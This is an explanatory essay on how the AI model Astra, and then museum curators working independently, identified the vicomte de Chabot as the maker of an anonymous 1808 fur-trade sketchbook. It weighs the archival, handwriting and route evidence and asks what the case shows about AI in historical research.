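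The thesis is free to read online. Reboul later turned it into a book, which Carpenter (2018) praised in a review for *H-France*, but the ebook cost $79.99. A model searching the open web was much more likely to find the thesis than the book.

### How the diary reached Cleveland

Chabot's papers are with Lafayette's because his daughter Olivia married into that family in 1846. She died in 1899, long after her father and her brother Philippe, so both men's papers probably passed to her at La Grange.

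These dates come from the Library of Congress' finding aid (a guide to an archive's contents), *Marie Joseph Paul Yves Roch Gilbert du Motier, Marquis de Lafayette Papers* (1996). It also resolves the doubt about when Chabot died. Philippe died in London in March 1875 and Chabot in Paris that July, so the genealogies seem to have the right year for both, and Chabot lived to 94.

Count René de Chambrun, a descendant of Lafayette's daughter Virginie, bought and restored La Grange with his wife. In 1956 they found the Lafayette papers in one of its towers, among family archives dating back to 1457. The count sorted and labelled them. In 1995 and 1996 the Library of Congress and a contractor filmed the collection in France, putting about 25,000 items on 64 reels. The papers of Chabot's family and the Lasteyries, Olivia's in-laws, begin on reel 53. Readers in Washington could use the film by July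 1996, according to the Library of Congress' *Microfilmed Lafayette Papers Now Available at LC* (1996).

Humphries told TechCrunch that the diary was in two archives, but 24 Канал's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra нашла автора загадочного альбома с эскизами Канады 1808 года* (2026), which summarises the interview, doesn't name them. At least four places are possible. The original should still be at La Grange, where the Josée and René de Chambrun Foundation owns the papers, according to Cleveland State University's page on the Library of Congress' *Marquis de Lafayette Papers 1757*. The Library of Congress has the papers on film, and Cleveland State, in Ohio, has a copy. Reboul used film at the French national archives in Paris. This is almost certainly another copy, because her bibliography lists reels 54 to 64, nearly the same range as the family's reels in Washington.

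The two archives are most likely Paris and Cleveland, since Reboul's notes lead to the first and Radar Digital names the second. In any case, the copies are all of one diary. (Anyone ordering the Paris film should check the shelfmark, because Reboul's bibliography has 529MI and her footnotes have 729MI.)

Cleveland State keeps its copy of the Library of Congress film in its library's Special Collections, where readers must fill in a consultation form to use it. Humphries wrote to the archives to ask for reproductions.

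### Why historians of the fur trade missed it

Humphries's explanation, as 24 Канал summarises it, is that the diary was known to a specialist on French refugees, whose sources historians of Canada and the fur trade don't usually read. He said that Astra's ability to search large and apparently unconnected collections went beyond what he would expect of his colleagues. (A museum curator had in fact found the diary earlier.)

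The cataloguing made the diary harder to find. The Library of Congress indexed the collection under Egypt, France, Great Britain and the United States, but not under Canada. It listed Chabot by his father's title, comte de Jarnac. The list of reels has only one line for his own papers, "Documents militaires, 1799-1829", under reel 55. A historian who searched the guide for Fort William or the North West Company would have found nothing. Browsing the film would have been slow, because each reel holds about 390 items on average and nobody can search microfilm by word.

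Finding the diary was much easier for someone who already had Chabot's name. The introduction to the finding aid mentions his "correspondence, reports, and journals" from service in Canada in 1807 and 1808, and the finding aid has been online since about 1997. A historian who suspected Chabot could probably have found that sentence in an afternoon. Astra may have seen the sentence too, though Radar Digital mentions only the footnote.

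So the footnote was probably less essential to finding the diary than press accounts suggest. Suspecting Chabot was the harder step, because without his name a historian of Lake Superior had no reason to open a guide to Lafayette's papers.

### What is in the diary

According to Radar Digital, the diary has about 162 handwritten pages and describes life in Canada in detail. At 150 to 200 words a page, that would be roughly 24,000 to 32,000 words. The diarist may also have made a book of pictures of the same journey. The diary is accompanied by letters and business records that contain information about the North West Company and the fur trade.

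Humphries calls the diary a major find in its own right, for historians of Canada as well as of the fur trade. In the TechCrunch interview, however, he called the discovery as a whole significant but unlikely to make anyone's career.

The diary is likely to be valuable because Chabot was new to the trade. Most surviving journals of the trade are by the company's own men, whose job was to record the weather, the furs and the supplies. They had little reason to explain a canoe brigade or a dinner at Fort William to people who saw them every year. Chabot probably wrote down things that the traders took for granted, and because he was travelling with the head of the firm, he probably saw more than most visitors.

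The business records are more puzzling, since a tourist would have little use for them. McGillivray may have given Chabot the papers because Chabot was curious, or Chabot may have been collecting information for the army. The finding aid lists reports among Chabot's Canadian papers and describes his time there as military service, so it is more likely that he was on duty for at least part of the stay. If he was reporting on the western posts, the papers would also interest historians of the War of 1812, because they would show what a British officer thought of Fort St. Joseph four years before the war.

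However, the finding aid dates Chabot's service in Canada to 1807 and 1808, and the artist was on a ship off Newfoundland in the spring of 1808. If Chabot spent that whole winter and spring in Montreal or Quebec, he wasn't the artist.

The simplest explanation for the mismatch in dates is that he wintered with the garrison at Halifax. Nova Scotia was a separate colony in 1808, but an archivist in 1996 would naturally have counted it as Canada, and a ship from Halifax to Quebec could pass within sight of Newfoundland. Alternatively, the dates might run from his orders rather than his arrival. The start of the diary, or the letters filed with it, may show which explanation is right.

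The film includes letters from Chabot's father, dating from about 1793 to 1813. Any written in 1808 could help to show where Chabot was, independently of the diary. Chabot's own letters to his father have disappeared, according to Reboul.

### Predicting what an unread diary would show

Astra predicted that the unread diary would support its hypothesis. If Chabot was the artist, his diary should place him at Chaudière Falls on 8 June and on Lake Huron some days later, and its handwriting should match that of the captions.

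The diary could also have proved Astra wrong. It could have shown that Chabot reached the falls on 10 June or turned back at Lake Huron, or that his d's had short, straight tails. He might also have complained about a fellow passenger whose sketching delayed everyone at the portages, which would have identified the unnamed second guest whom Frobisher's entry could not rule out.

Most other sources about Chabot could not have tested the name. Another genealogy of the Rohan-Chabots, for example, would have given the same parents and the same wedding whether or not he painted, so it would not have helped Humphries learn whether he was the artist. A record of Chabot's movements that summer was worth ordering because its contents depended on whether Astra was right.

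A model can produce plausible names much faster than a historian can check them. Humphries could hardly have ordered film from an archive for each of the hundreds of people in the documents. With a name and a particular manuscript, he needed to make only one request, which had a good chance of showing whether to keep considering Chabot.

A prediction made before anyone compares the documents is also harder to fudge. Anyone who compares 162 pages of diary with 34 pages of pictures will find some coincidences, whoever made the drawings. Astra had named Chabot before Humphries made the comparison. But its prediction was general. Neither Radar Digital nor 24 Канал reports that Astra predicted any particular entry, such as the one for 18 June in which Chabot mentions making a sketch.

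The test could easily have been inconclusive, because diarists skip weeks and many people who draw never write about it. If Chabot had left out June, the identification would have depended on the handwriting alone.

Humphries also tried the question on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. According to Radar Digital, it named Chabot too, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary. With only that answer, Humphries would have had a plausible name but no way to test it until he found one himself. The online finding aid might have led him to one fairly soon, so Astra's advantage here was real but not enormous.

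The press accounts differ a little on how Astra found the diary. Radar Digital puts Frobisher's entry before the footnote, while 24 Канал describes the footnote as the breakthrough. If Astra read the footnote first, the diary's existence may have suggested Chabot's name, and Astra would not have needed a separate step to find a test for it. The test was equally good in either order, because Astra still didn't know what Chabot had written.

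## How was the attribution checked, and how strong is the proof?

Once Humphries had copies of Chabot's diary, he compared them with the sketchbook. According to Radar Digital, he concluded that the handwriting, the route and an entry in which Chabot describes making a drawing together settled the question of authorship. He is very probably right. But the press accounts treat the entry about the drawing as the decisive evidence, and without the handwriting, several other explanations for that entry would be possible.

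### Getting the diary

The press accounts don't say when Humphries requested the copies or how long he waited for them. He began testing Astra in late October and published on 24 November, so the run, the request, the archives' reply, the comparison and about three days of writing all happened within roughly a month. That is fast for archival work, but far slower than Astra's run, which took 22 minutes.

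If the reproductions came from the microfilm, they were good enough to compare letter shapes. Such film usually loses the colour of the ink and shows little of the paper, so Humphries probably couldn't have used it to tell whether the two books came from the same stationer or whether Chabot used the same ink in both.

Nobody has reported whether he read all 162 pages or went straight to June. A reader who looks only for matches will not notice conflicts. For example, if the diary placed Chabot in Quebec during a week when the artist was drawing churches near Montreal, someone who went straight to 6 June would miss it.

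### Handwriting

GeekWeek's *Tajemniczy szkicownik sprzed lat. AI odkryła autora w zaledwie 22 minuty* (2026), the Polish article that credited Humphries with Reboul's thesis, reports that Humphries thought the handwriting in the two books looked identical, although he says he is no expert. Radar Digital mentions only similarities. Neither article specifies which letters match.

The obvious letterforms to compare are the forward-running capitals and long-tailed d's of the captions. A diary full of curled d's would prove little, because many people who learned to write in the eighteenth century, in French as well as in English, curled the top of a d back to the left. But the tails in the captions are unusual because they reach back over the whole word, so it would be a much better match if Chabot's do the same.

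Comparing the same word in both books is easier than comparing single letters. Chabot's diary should contain many of the place names in the captions, so a reader could put his "Chambly" beside the artist's. Spelling may help too. The caption on folio 17r is "Fort at St. Joseph's", and not everyone would have used the possessive. If Chabot regularly wrote the name that way, it would be slight further evidence that he was the artist.

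The main difficulty is that the captions are short. At five words each, the 34 captions would come to only about 170 words, plus the labels on the buildings in the drawing of the fort. A person's handwriting also varies with the occasion. An artist might letter a caption slowly under a finished watercolour, then scribble a diary entry after twelve hours in a canoe. Anyone comparing the two has to decide how much difference to accept before concluding that different people wrote them.

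Specialists can disagree about attributions for years. In *Connoisseurship, Art History, and the Paleographical Impasse in Middle English Studies* (2022), the art historian Sonja Drimmer described a long dispute over who copied the manuscripts of Chaucer and other medieval English poets. Some palaeographers (people who study old handwriting) had named the scribes, but their colleagues remain divided over the names because they disagree about how much one scribe's writing could vary. Drimmer doubts that palaeography alone can end the dispute, and argues that scholars also need to know the historical conditions in which the manuscripts were made.

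The sketchbook should be easier to attribute than a medieval manuscript, because medieval scribes often wrote in a shared professional script that hid some of their personal habits, and a gentleman in 1808 had less reason to hide his. Humphries could also check where Chabot was and when, which is the kind of outside evidence Drimmer asks for.

Humphries says he is no expert, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his opinion. If a non-expert finds two handwriting samples identical at first sight, the resemblance is probably close. But non-experts are also more likely to mistake a common style for one person's habits. Humphries isn't a trained examiner, but he has spent years reading traders' journals and account books from this period, so he knows what ordinary handwriting of the time looks like.

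A bigger problem is that he knew whose diary he was reading. He had wanted an answer since 2022, and Astra had just given him one. A blind comparison would deal with this. Someone could mix photographs of Chabot's diary with pages by ten other people writing around 1808, including McGillivray and Walsh, and ask a palaeographer which of them, if any, wrote the captions. A palaeographer who guessed among the eleven would pick Chabot one time in eleven, and two who guessed separately would both pick him one time in 121. The test would be cheap and much more convincing than one historian's impression.

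### Route and dates

GeekWeek reports that the dates in the two books coincided, and quotes Humphries as saying that Chabot was in the right places at the right times. Radar Digital also reports that the dates and places matched. But it gives only one date from Chabot's diary, 18 June, so its readers can't check the rest of the journey.

Only three of the drawings are dated, so there can't be many exact matches. One of the three is the view of Chaudière Falls, dated 8 June. If Chabot recorded being at the falls that day, his record agrees with the estimate from Frobisher's entry and the speed of a light canoe, which suggested he could have been there.

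The undated drawings are a looser test, because each one only has to fit between the drawings before and after it. The drawing of Fort St. Joseph comes after the one of the falls, so Chabot's arrival at the fort on 18 June fits, but so would an arrival on the 16th or the 25th. The order of the stops is a stricter test, because a diarist is unlikely to have visited all the places in the sketchbook in the same order by chance.

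Given Frobisher's entry, Chabot's diary was likely to pass the part of this test that covers the journey west, whether or not he painted. A diary kept by anyone else in McGillivray's party would have passed it too.

Diary entries from the spring would be more useful. Most of the people who went west that June would not have visited both Chambly and Sir John Johnson's house in the preceding weeks, so if Chabot wrote about both, it is much less likely that another passenger was the artist. An entry about passing Newfoundland would be better still, and would also remove the doubt raised by the Library of Congress dating his Canadian service from 1807. Neither Radar Digital nor GeekWeek mentions when the diary begins.

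### "I made a sketch"

Chabot reached Fort St. Joseph on 18 June 1808 and recorded that he drew it. Radar Digital quotes his words "I made a sketch" and reports that he described the same view of the fort that one of the Yale drawings shows. The TechCrunch interview, as Ammon News reprints it, adds that he gave a detailed account of making the drawing. The drawing is almost certainly the one on folio 17r, though neither source gives the page.

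It isn't clear what language Chabot wrote this in. Radar Digital quotes it in English and doesn't mention a translation. English is quite possible, since Chabot used it even in letters to his French father. But if he kept the diary in French, the quotation is a translation. Radar Digital also publishes in Portuguese and Spanish, so the words may have been translated into one of those languages and then into English.

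The original wording matters because Chabot was an army officer who had just arrived at a frontier fort, and he might have drawn either a map or a picture. If he wrote in French, *croquis* would mean a quick drawing and *plan* would mean a map. "Sketch" is ambiguous, because British officers of the time used it for rough maps as well as pictures. The best reason to think he drew a picture is that he described a view, which a map doesn't show.

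The more specific Chabot's description is, the more it proves. If the drawing shows the fort from the landing place, and Chabot wrote only that he drew it from there, the match is weak, because travellers arriving by canoe saw the fort first from the water and many would have chosen the same spot. The match would be much stronger if he mentioned something that another artist might well have left out, such as a canoe in the foreground or one building half hidden behind another.

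The labels on the drawing can also be checked against Chabot's entry. A visitor who had landed that day would have needed someone to tell him what the buildings were. Chabot may have written about a tour of the fort, or about dining with an officer who explained it to him. If his names for the buildings match the labels, the drawing and the entry probably came from the same visit.

The entry is direct evidence for only one drawing. The attribution of the other 33 illustrated pages depends on one person having filled the whole book, which the captions should show if the handwriting is the same throughout. Someone could also list every sketch Chabot mentions in the diary and see how many are in the book. A few missing ones wouldn't matter, since he could have given drawings away. But if he described sketching at six places and the book showed only one of them, the fort, that would be a serious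 problem.

### Could someone else have made the drawings?

There are at least three other ways to explain a diary that fits the sketchbook this well.

A companion could easily have sat beside Chabot and sketched the same view. Neither the dates nor the entry for 18 June rules this out, because the companion would have been there on the same dates, and the entry shows only that Chabot drew the fort, not that he was the only one who did. The handwriting does rule it out if the match is sound, since a companion would have captioned his own drawings in his own writing.

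The sketchbook could also be a copy. People often copied travel sketches into albums for friends and relatives, and a cousin in Ireland might have copied Chabot's, dates included. The route and the entry would fit such a copy perfectly. The handwriting again counts against this, because the copyist would normally have written the captions. Chabot's wife Isabella is an obvious candidate, and she kept her own diary, so anyone who doubted the match could compare her handwriting as well.

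The handwriting would not rule out that the sketchbook is a neat copy Chabot made after the journey. He would still be the artist, but historians would have to be more careful with the drawing of the fort, because he might have tidied up the buildings from memory. The paper might show whether the sketchbook is a later copy. From 1794 many British papermakers put the year in their watermarks, so a sheet marked 1810 could not have been used on the journey in 1808. An earlier year would prove less, because Chabot could have made a later copy on old paper.

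The third possibility is that Chabot drew the fort but his drawing is lost, and another traveller made Yale's sketchbook. Chabot might have drawn the fort on a loose sheet to go with a military report. The entry alone can't rule this out, because it shows that he made a drawing but not that it is the one in Yale's book. However, the other traveller's handwriting would have had to match Chabot's, and he would have had to take a very similar route and choose very similar views. The similar route and views are unlikely but possible, because everybody used the river.

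So the handwriting is the main evidence against all three. But it only identifies who wrote the captions, and Chabot could have captioned a friend's drawings. The entry is evidence against this, because in it Chabot wrote that he made the sketch himself. To explain both pieces of evidence another way, a sceptic would have to suppose that a friend filled the book, and that Chabot captioned it and separately drew the same view of the fort. Nobody has proposed this, and there is no evidence for it.

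Forgery is even less likely. A forger could have used the diary, which has been on film since the 1990s, but he would surely have put the vicomte's name somewhere in the sketchbook to raise its price.

### A worked example in odds

Odds are a convenient way to combine the three tests. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the real probabilities.

Suppose that before any of the tests, Chabot is one of about 300 equally likely candidates, so the odds that he was the artist are about 1 to 300. Each test multiplies the odds by how many times more likely its result is if Chabot was the artist than if someone else was. For example, if the artist's diary would certainly fit the route and dates, and one in 30 of the other candidates would fit them too, that test multiplies the odds by 30.

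Now suppose that the handwriting match has a factor of 10 and the entry for 18 June a factor of 50:

Route and dates: 1/300 × 30 = 1/10, or odds of 1 to 10 (about 9%)

Handwriting: 1/10 × 10 = 1, or even odds (50%)

Entry for 18 June: 1 × 50 = 50, or odds of 50 to 1 (about 98%)

In the first line, the fitting itinerary makes Chabot 30 times more likely to be the artist than before, but there are so many candidates that he is still probably the wrong man. He is a safe choice only after all three tests.

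The factor for the handwriting is the easiest to dispute, since Humphries isn't an expert and knew what he hoped to find. If that factor is only 3, the odds after the second test are 3 to 10, and the entry raises them to 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The chance that the attribution is wrong rises from about 2% to about 6%, but most people would still accept the name.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't make the result of another more likely, apart from what it shows about who the artist was. The handwriting and the route are close to independent, because the shape of Chabot's d's has nothing to do with where he was in June. The route and the entry overlap more, because anyone travelling with McGillivray that summer would have stopped at Fort St. Joseph. Chabot's arrival there is therefore part of the route evidence,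 and the entry adds only the sketch and the view. If half the entry's weight comes from the date and place, a factor of 50 counts that evidence twice. With a factor of 10 for the sketch alone, and the handwriting back at 10, the odds are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

The tests are also dependent in a less obvious way, because Humphries judged all three and already had a name in mind. If he was inclined to see matches, he may have been too generous each time, and multiplying the factors would multiply those errors too. A second reader would help with this more than a fourth test judged by Humphries.

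The factors also depend on who the rival is, which so far has been anyone in the documents. If the rival is instead an unnamed guest in McGillivray's party, and he and Chabot start out equally likely, the shared route has a factor of 1 because it fits both men equally well. The entry might have a factor of only 2, since two people who liked drawing could both have drawn the fort. With a factor of 10 for the handwriting, the odds on Chabot are 20 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 without it. The handwriting is therefore much stronger evidence than the entry when the rival is a fellow passenger, although the entry is the best evidence when the rival is a stranger, as Radar Digital says.

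The example leaves out one piece of separate support. As Humphries learned after he published, two museum historians had already named Chabot independently.

### What Yale has done

A Yale librarian whom Humphries contacted welcomed the finding, but the university had not yet acted on it, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Business Insider interview. Yale did not answer Business Insider's request for comment. Radar Digital wrote on 26 November that the identification was an attribution supported by Humphries's research, not a formal update of the catalogue.

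None of this suggests that Yale has doubts. Humphries published on a Tuesday and spoke to Business Insider on Wednesday, and 凤凰网's summary was online that evening, New Haven time, the day before Thanksgiving. A library would be rash to change a catalogue entry in a day and a half because of a blog post. No one has reported whether Yale has changed it since.

Martin (2024), an archivist at the Massachusetts Historical Society, explains that archives try to identify who wrote anonymous manuscripts, and that when this fails, they can still catalogue them by subject, place and period. Humphries noticed the sketchbook because its catalogue entry mentioned the journey. That entry would not have helped a historian of French émigrés, who would be more likely to search for Chabot or his family.

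Cataloguers can enter an uncertain name as "attributed to", with a note on who made the attribution and why. Yale could do that now at little risk, because it would only have to change the note if someone later found a better candidate.

To formally confirm the attribution, an examiner would need to see both originals, or at least good colour photographs of them. The examiner could do the blind comparison, look for watermarks, and check whether the same person wrote all the captions.

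An article in a scholarly journal would be useful in a different way, because referees could ask to see the evidence. They would probably want the entry for 18 June in its original language, photographs of the matching letters, and a list of every place in the sketchbook with the date Chabot was there, and they might also ask who else was in the canoe.

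## Who else reached the same name, and how?

After Humphries published his first post on 24 November, he heard from Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park in Thunder Bay, who had been trying for several years to find out who made the sketchbook. In his second post, dated 7 December, Humphries reports that Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while working on an exhibition shown only in person. They hadn't published their findings or put them online. Zettek also later found Chabot's diary.

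Humphries wrote the second post partly to make sure they got credit. He had also learned that a picture he sent to Parks Canada had started their investigation.

### The picture sent to Parks Canada

In December 2022 Humphries wrote to staff at Parks Canada, the federal agency that looks after Fort St. Joseph, because he thought the labelled drawing of the fort might interest them. In January 2023 he sent the agency's field historian for Ontario a copy of the drawing and the reference for the sketchbook at Yale. He still had no idea who the artist was.

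They corresponded a little more, but he heard nothing after that winter. When he took his family back to the fort in the summer of 2026, he didn't see the drawing on display. He remembers thinking it must not have been very important after all.

A historian at Fort St. Joseph had forwarded his material in the winter of 2023, which is presumably how it reached Fort William Historical Park, a provincial attraction that is not part of Parks Canada. The curators would have learned little from the drawing alone, since it has only a caption and some labels. The Yale reference was more useful because it let them ask the library for the rest of the pages.

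Humphries asked the curators who the artist was, but he couldn't have told them the answer. They gave him theirs only after he had published Astra's. The two identifications are therefore independent, although his curiosity prompted both.

### What the curators did

Humphries describes the curators' research as "remarkably similar" to Astra's. His reply to his critics depends on this likeness, so he had some reason to stress it. But the two investigations did arrive at the same name and the same diary. Zettek and Patterson had the name before the diary, which shows that a researcher can identify Chabot without it.

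The curators' agreement adds more to the case for Chabot if they used different evidence from Astra. If they relied on the same documents, such as Frobisher's entry for 6 June, their agreement is good evidence that Astra read them correctly, but weaker evidence that Chabot was the artist. For example, if Frobisher left a second guest out of his entry, the omission would have misled both the curators and Astra.

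Zettek's opinion of the handwriting would be especially valuable, because Humphries had Astra's answer in mind when he compared the two books. Zettek would also have known whose diary he was reading, but he had no answer from a model to confirm. If he wrote down his opinion before November 2026, his notes would be the closest thing so far to a second reader's report.

The curators had a practical reason to care who the artist was. The park is a reconstruction of the North West Company's post, with fifty buildings on 25 acres. The builders used some of the surviving pictures as a guide, according to *Fur Trade Fort William*, the Ontario Historical Society's notice for a lecture by Patterson. A sketch by someone who was there in 1808 is a better guide than a copy made decades later, and a name and a date help to tell them apart.

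### Which exhibition was it?

The obvious candidate is an exhibition of Fort William pictures that Patterson curated at the Thunder Bay Museum. According to its web page, Fort William Historical Park's *Fur Trade Fort William*, the exhibition ran from October 2023 to March 2024 and had 45 works by 18 artists. Krasowski reports in *Thunder Bay art exhibit chronicles fur-trade era* that some of the works were reproductions from Yale. Patterson told her that roughly the first eight paintings on the wall covered the North West Company's years there, from 1803 to 1821, so a drawing from 1808 would have belonged with them.

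The dates don't fit very well, though. Two years before Zettek contacted Humphries would be late 2024, about eight months after the exhibition closed. Humphries may have been rounding, or the curators may have been preparing a different exhibition. The reproductions from Yale aren't decisive either, because Yale has a large collection on the North American West and could have supplied other pictures.

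If it was this exhibition, the curators probably had their answer within about nine months of Humphries's January 2023 letter. If they reached it in late 2024, they took nearly two years.

### The same question to Claude Fable 5.2

Humphries also tried the question on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which named Chabot in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Radar Digital doesn't report how Fable reached the name.

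From 24 November, when Humphries published his post, any model that could search the web might have found it instead of working out the name itself. Humphries almost certainly did this rerun before then, because Radar Digital described it on 26 November in an article based on his post. Nobody can repeat the test so cleanly now. A new model would need training data that predates Humphries's posts and the press coverage, and would have to work without the web or with those pages blocked.

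Humphries was more likely to let a hint slip into the prompt in the rerun than in Astra's run, because by then he had Astra's answer and perhaps the diary too. This doesn't matter if he pasted in the same minimal prompt, but if he rephrased it, he might have steered Fable, for example by asking about a visitor when he had first asked about an artist.

Fable's answer shows that Astra wasn't the only model that could find Chabot. But it isn't independent evidence for the attribution, as a palaeographer's judgment would be, because both models probably read many of the same documents, and companies train their models on much of the same public text.

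The rerun also doesn't show that Astra is the better historian. A model can take a different path each time it gets the same question, and the reports describe only one attempt by each model. If both models would find the diary in half of their attempts, there would still be a one in four chance that Astra found it and Fable missed it when each tried once. Ten attempts with each model would be a much better comparison, and would take about ten hours in all at these speeds.

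The table compares the three investigations.

| | Zettek and Patterson | Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the name | Between several months and two years, alongside other work | 22 minutes | About 35 minutes |
| Route to the name | A process "remarkably similar" to Astra's, according to Humphries | Dates and places in the sketchbook, and Frobisher's diary | Not described by Radar Digital |
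| Chabot's diary | Zettek found it after they had the name | Found a reference to it in a thesis | Not found |
| Check | Possible once Zettek had the diary | Humphries compared the diary with the sketchbook | None from its own findings |

### Could the models have found the curators' answer?

Two people had already identified the artist when Humphries ran his tests, so the models could have picked up some trace of the answer from a web search or their training data.

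If the exhibition was the one in Thunder Bay, it is the most likely source of a leak. Patterson gave a free public lecture about it on 26 November 2023. According to the Ontario Historical Society's notice, he would discuss who the artists were and why they had come to the region, and most of them were little-known amateurs who sketched the fort while passing through. If he already had Chabot's name, the lecture was a natural place to mention it. The galleries were to be open afterwards for people attending in person, according to the notice, which suggests that others could watch from home and that a recording may exist. Patterson also discussed the exhibition in an interview with the CBC radio programme *Superior Morning*.

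Neither the notice nor the park's web page mentions Chabot or the sketchbook. If Patterson said the name aloud in a recording, a model could have found it only through a transcript, and automatic captions might well have got the name wrong. A visitor could also have photographed a label in the exhibition and posted the picture, or one of the curators could have discussed Chabot with an AI system whose maker trains on users' conversations. No source reports either event.

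There are better reasons to think that Astra worked without such help. Humphries reports that the curators hadn't posted their findings. The two documents that Radar Digital credits for Astra's answer, Frobisher's diary and Reboul's thesis, have nothing to do with the museum. And if Astra had found a web page that named the artist, it would have had good reason to cite the page, which would have been much stronger support than one line in a merchant's diary.

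A name partly recalled from training would be harder to notice. Someone could test for this by turning off web search and asking both models who made the sketchbook. The versions Humphries used came out before his post, so they couldn't have learned the answer from it. If they named Chabot, their training data probably included the connection. If they didn't, the name would be much more likely to have come from the search. This test would take a few minutes, but no one has reported trying it.

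### Could a person have done it?

Humphries at first doubted that a person could replicate Astra's work, but conceded to Business Insider the next day that people could. The curators have since confirmed that two people found the name and that one of them also found the diary.

According to 凤凰网, Humphries also doubted that anyone would spend years on this question, but Zettek had already done so. An academic historian might have found the question too small, but for a museum that interprets Fort William, a picture of the journey there in 1808 is close to the centre of its work.

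Zettek reached the same diary as Astra, and Humphries now describes the two investigations as very alike. Punto Informatico reports that Astra's method struck him because no human colleague would have taken that route, but the Italian site is paraphrasing an interview, and he may have put it more cautiously. People rarely read outside their own field, but someone with a good reason to look for Chabot's papers will do it.

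Astra was certainly much faster than the curators, but it is easy to exaggerate the difference. If the curators needed 22 months, from January 2023 to November 2024, then Astra's 22 minutes made it about 44,000 times as fast. But this compares the length of one computer session with calendar time. Patterson also oversees the park's costume department, trains its staff and often works on the site in character, so he can't have spent most of those months on the sketchbook. If the two men worked 80 hours between them (an invented figure), the ratio falls to about 220, which would still matter to any museum with many unsigned drawings.

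### A "major historical mystery"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had a commercial interest in Astra, praised it for solving a major historical mystery. "Major" is hard to defend, because few people knew about the sketchbook. 凤凰网 remarks that its authorship is far less important than the Riemann hypothesis, the famous mathematical problem that AI had helped to prove the same month.

Only three people are known to have worked on the question: Humphries, from 2022, and the two curators, from 2023 at the earliest. Two of them solved it before Astra did. The press has also described the mystery as two centuries old, which misleadingly suggests that generations of scholars had failed to solve it.

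Whether Astra made a discovery depends on what the word is used for. Historians usually credit whoever publishes first, which was Humphries. But Zettek and Patterson knew the name before he did, and he was right to say so as soon as he found out. Their earlier identification doesn't weaken the result as a test of the model, just as a student who works out a proof without seeing the answer shows the same ability whether or not the teacher already has it.

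### Is this what historians do?

Humphries's larger claim was that this narrow task is representative of historical research as a whole. After the first post, some readers objected that it isn't. He takes the objection seriously because, if the sketchbook is an unusual kind of problem, Astra's success is little evidence of how well it would do the rest of historians' work.

Historians otherwise reacted fairly calmly. According to 凤凰网, they asked Humphries how he had done the research and joked about Chabot and chatbots. Some also pointed out, as he had, that people could have done the same work. Mathematicians had taken AI's successes in their field much harder, and one, Steven Strogatz, wept on the podcast *The Daily*.

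The objection has merit, because the question about the sketchbook has one short answer, and a document existed that could confirm it. Most historians spend much of their time on questions without such an answer, such as why the North West Company merged with its rivals or how voyageurs' families lived when the men were away. Two historians can agree on every name and date in the documents and still disagree about those questions. Humphries seems to hold a similar view. 24 Канал reports that he doesn't consider the models ready for deep historical interpretation, partly because its readers will be human.

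The choice of problem also favoured the model in some ways. Breen, the historian with the checklist for choosing such problems, expects models to do best on questions that need several languages, advanced mathematics or searches across separate fields. The sketchbook needed a search across fields, from the fur trade to French refugees. A question that depended on long familiarity with a single archive would have suited Astra less.

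Humphries replies that Zettek, a professional public historian (one who works for museums or historic sites rather than a university), had pursued the same question as part of his job. This answers anyone who thought no real historian would bother with it. Humphries concludes that the task might represent at least one type of work historians do, a much weaker claim than the one in his first post.

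Even the smaller claim has weaker support than it seems. Humphries chose the sketchbook for his test, and the curators were working on it because he had sent the picture to Parks Canada. If they had come across it on their own, their work would be better evidence that historians in general take up such questions. They did decide for themselves that it was worth several years of occasional work, but attribution is an ordinary part of a curator's job and a smaller part of most professors' work.

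Humphries also draws a parallel with mathematics and software. When AI first solved some of the problems that Paul Erdős had left open, many mathematicians replied that professionals didn't really study such problems. Software engineers similarly expected AI to be good only at routine code. AI then moved on to much harder work in both fields. The parallel is a fair warning against judging the future by the first easy successes, though Humphries accepts that nothing guarantees the same course in the humanities. But it concerns what models may do later, and the critics could be right about the sketchbook even if a model writes an excellent history of the fur trade next year.

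One can also object to his phrase "end to end", because Humphries himself found the sketchbook, decided that its maker was worth identifying, ordered the diary, judged the match and wrote up the result. Astra did the part in between. Humphries had been unable to do that part for four years, so it was plainly the hardest for him, but historians usually count the rest as research too. Zettek and Patterson came closer to doing the whole job, although they did not publish it.

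### The questions Astra didn't settle

Astra offered only cautious guesses on some of Humphries's other questions about the fur trade. 24 Канал reports that this happened sometimes and that the guesses concerned authorship. Punto Informatico reports that it happened "often" and describes the questions as still open. Both articles retell the same TechCrunch interview of 30 November, so the difference probably comes from translation. The English reprint on Ammon News is closer to "sometimes".

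None of them reports how many questions he tried, so nobody can calculate Astra's success rate. The sketchbook could be the only success in two attempts, a rate of 50%, or the only one in forty, a rate of 2.5%. A historian with many unsigned manuscripts would want to know the rate, because at 2.5% Astra would fail to identify who made most of them.

The missing number matters all the more because Humphries naturally wrote about his best result. A weak model will produce a striking success if someone asks it enough questions. For example, a model that solves only 5% of such problems still has a 64% chance of solving at least one of twenty:

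1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So we should expect about one success from twenty attempts with a model that nearly always fails, but we might also see one from a single attempt with a very good model.

Even an exact count of attempts would leave the success rate very uncertain if there were only a few. With one success in ten attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 45%. The questions were also probably not equally hard, since the documents needed to answer some of them may not be in any digital collection, or may have burned in the nineteenth century.

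A cautious answer is sometimes the right one, because the evidence for a name may not exist. A confident wrong name would be much worse, because a historian might spend weeks in an archive before finding the mistake. Suppose Astra were given twenty questions, hedged on fifteen and gave firm names for the other five, four of them correct. It would have solved only 20% of the problems, but 80% of its firm answers would have been right, and a historian could save the archive trips for those. Neither article reports whether Astra gave Humphries any firm answers that turned out to be wrong.

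A proper test would use a list of problems fixed in advance and count correct names, wrong names and refusals to choose. Such problems are hard to find, because the examiner has to know the answers and the model can't be able to look them up. Zettek and Patterson's work suggests looking in other museums, which probably also have attributions that their staff worked out for a label or an internal file and never put online. A few dozen of those would make a better test than any single sketchbook.
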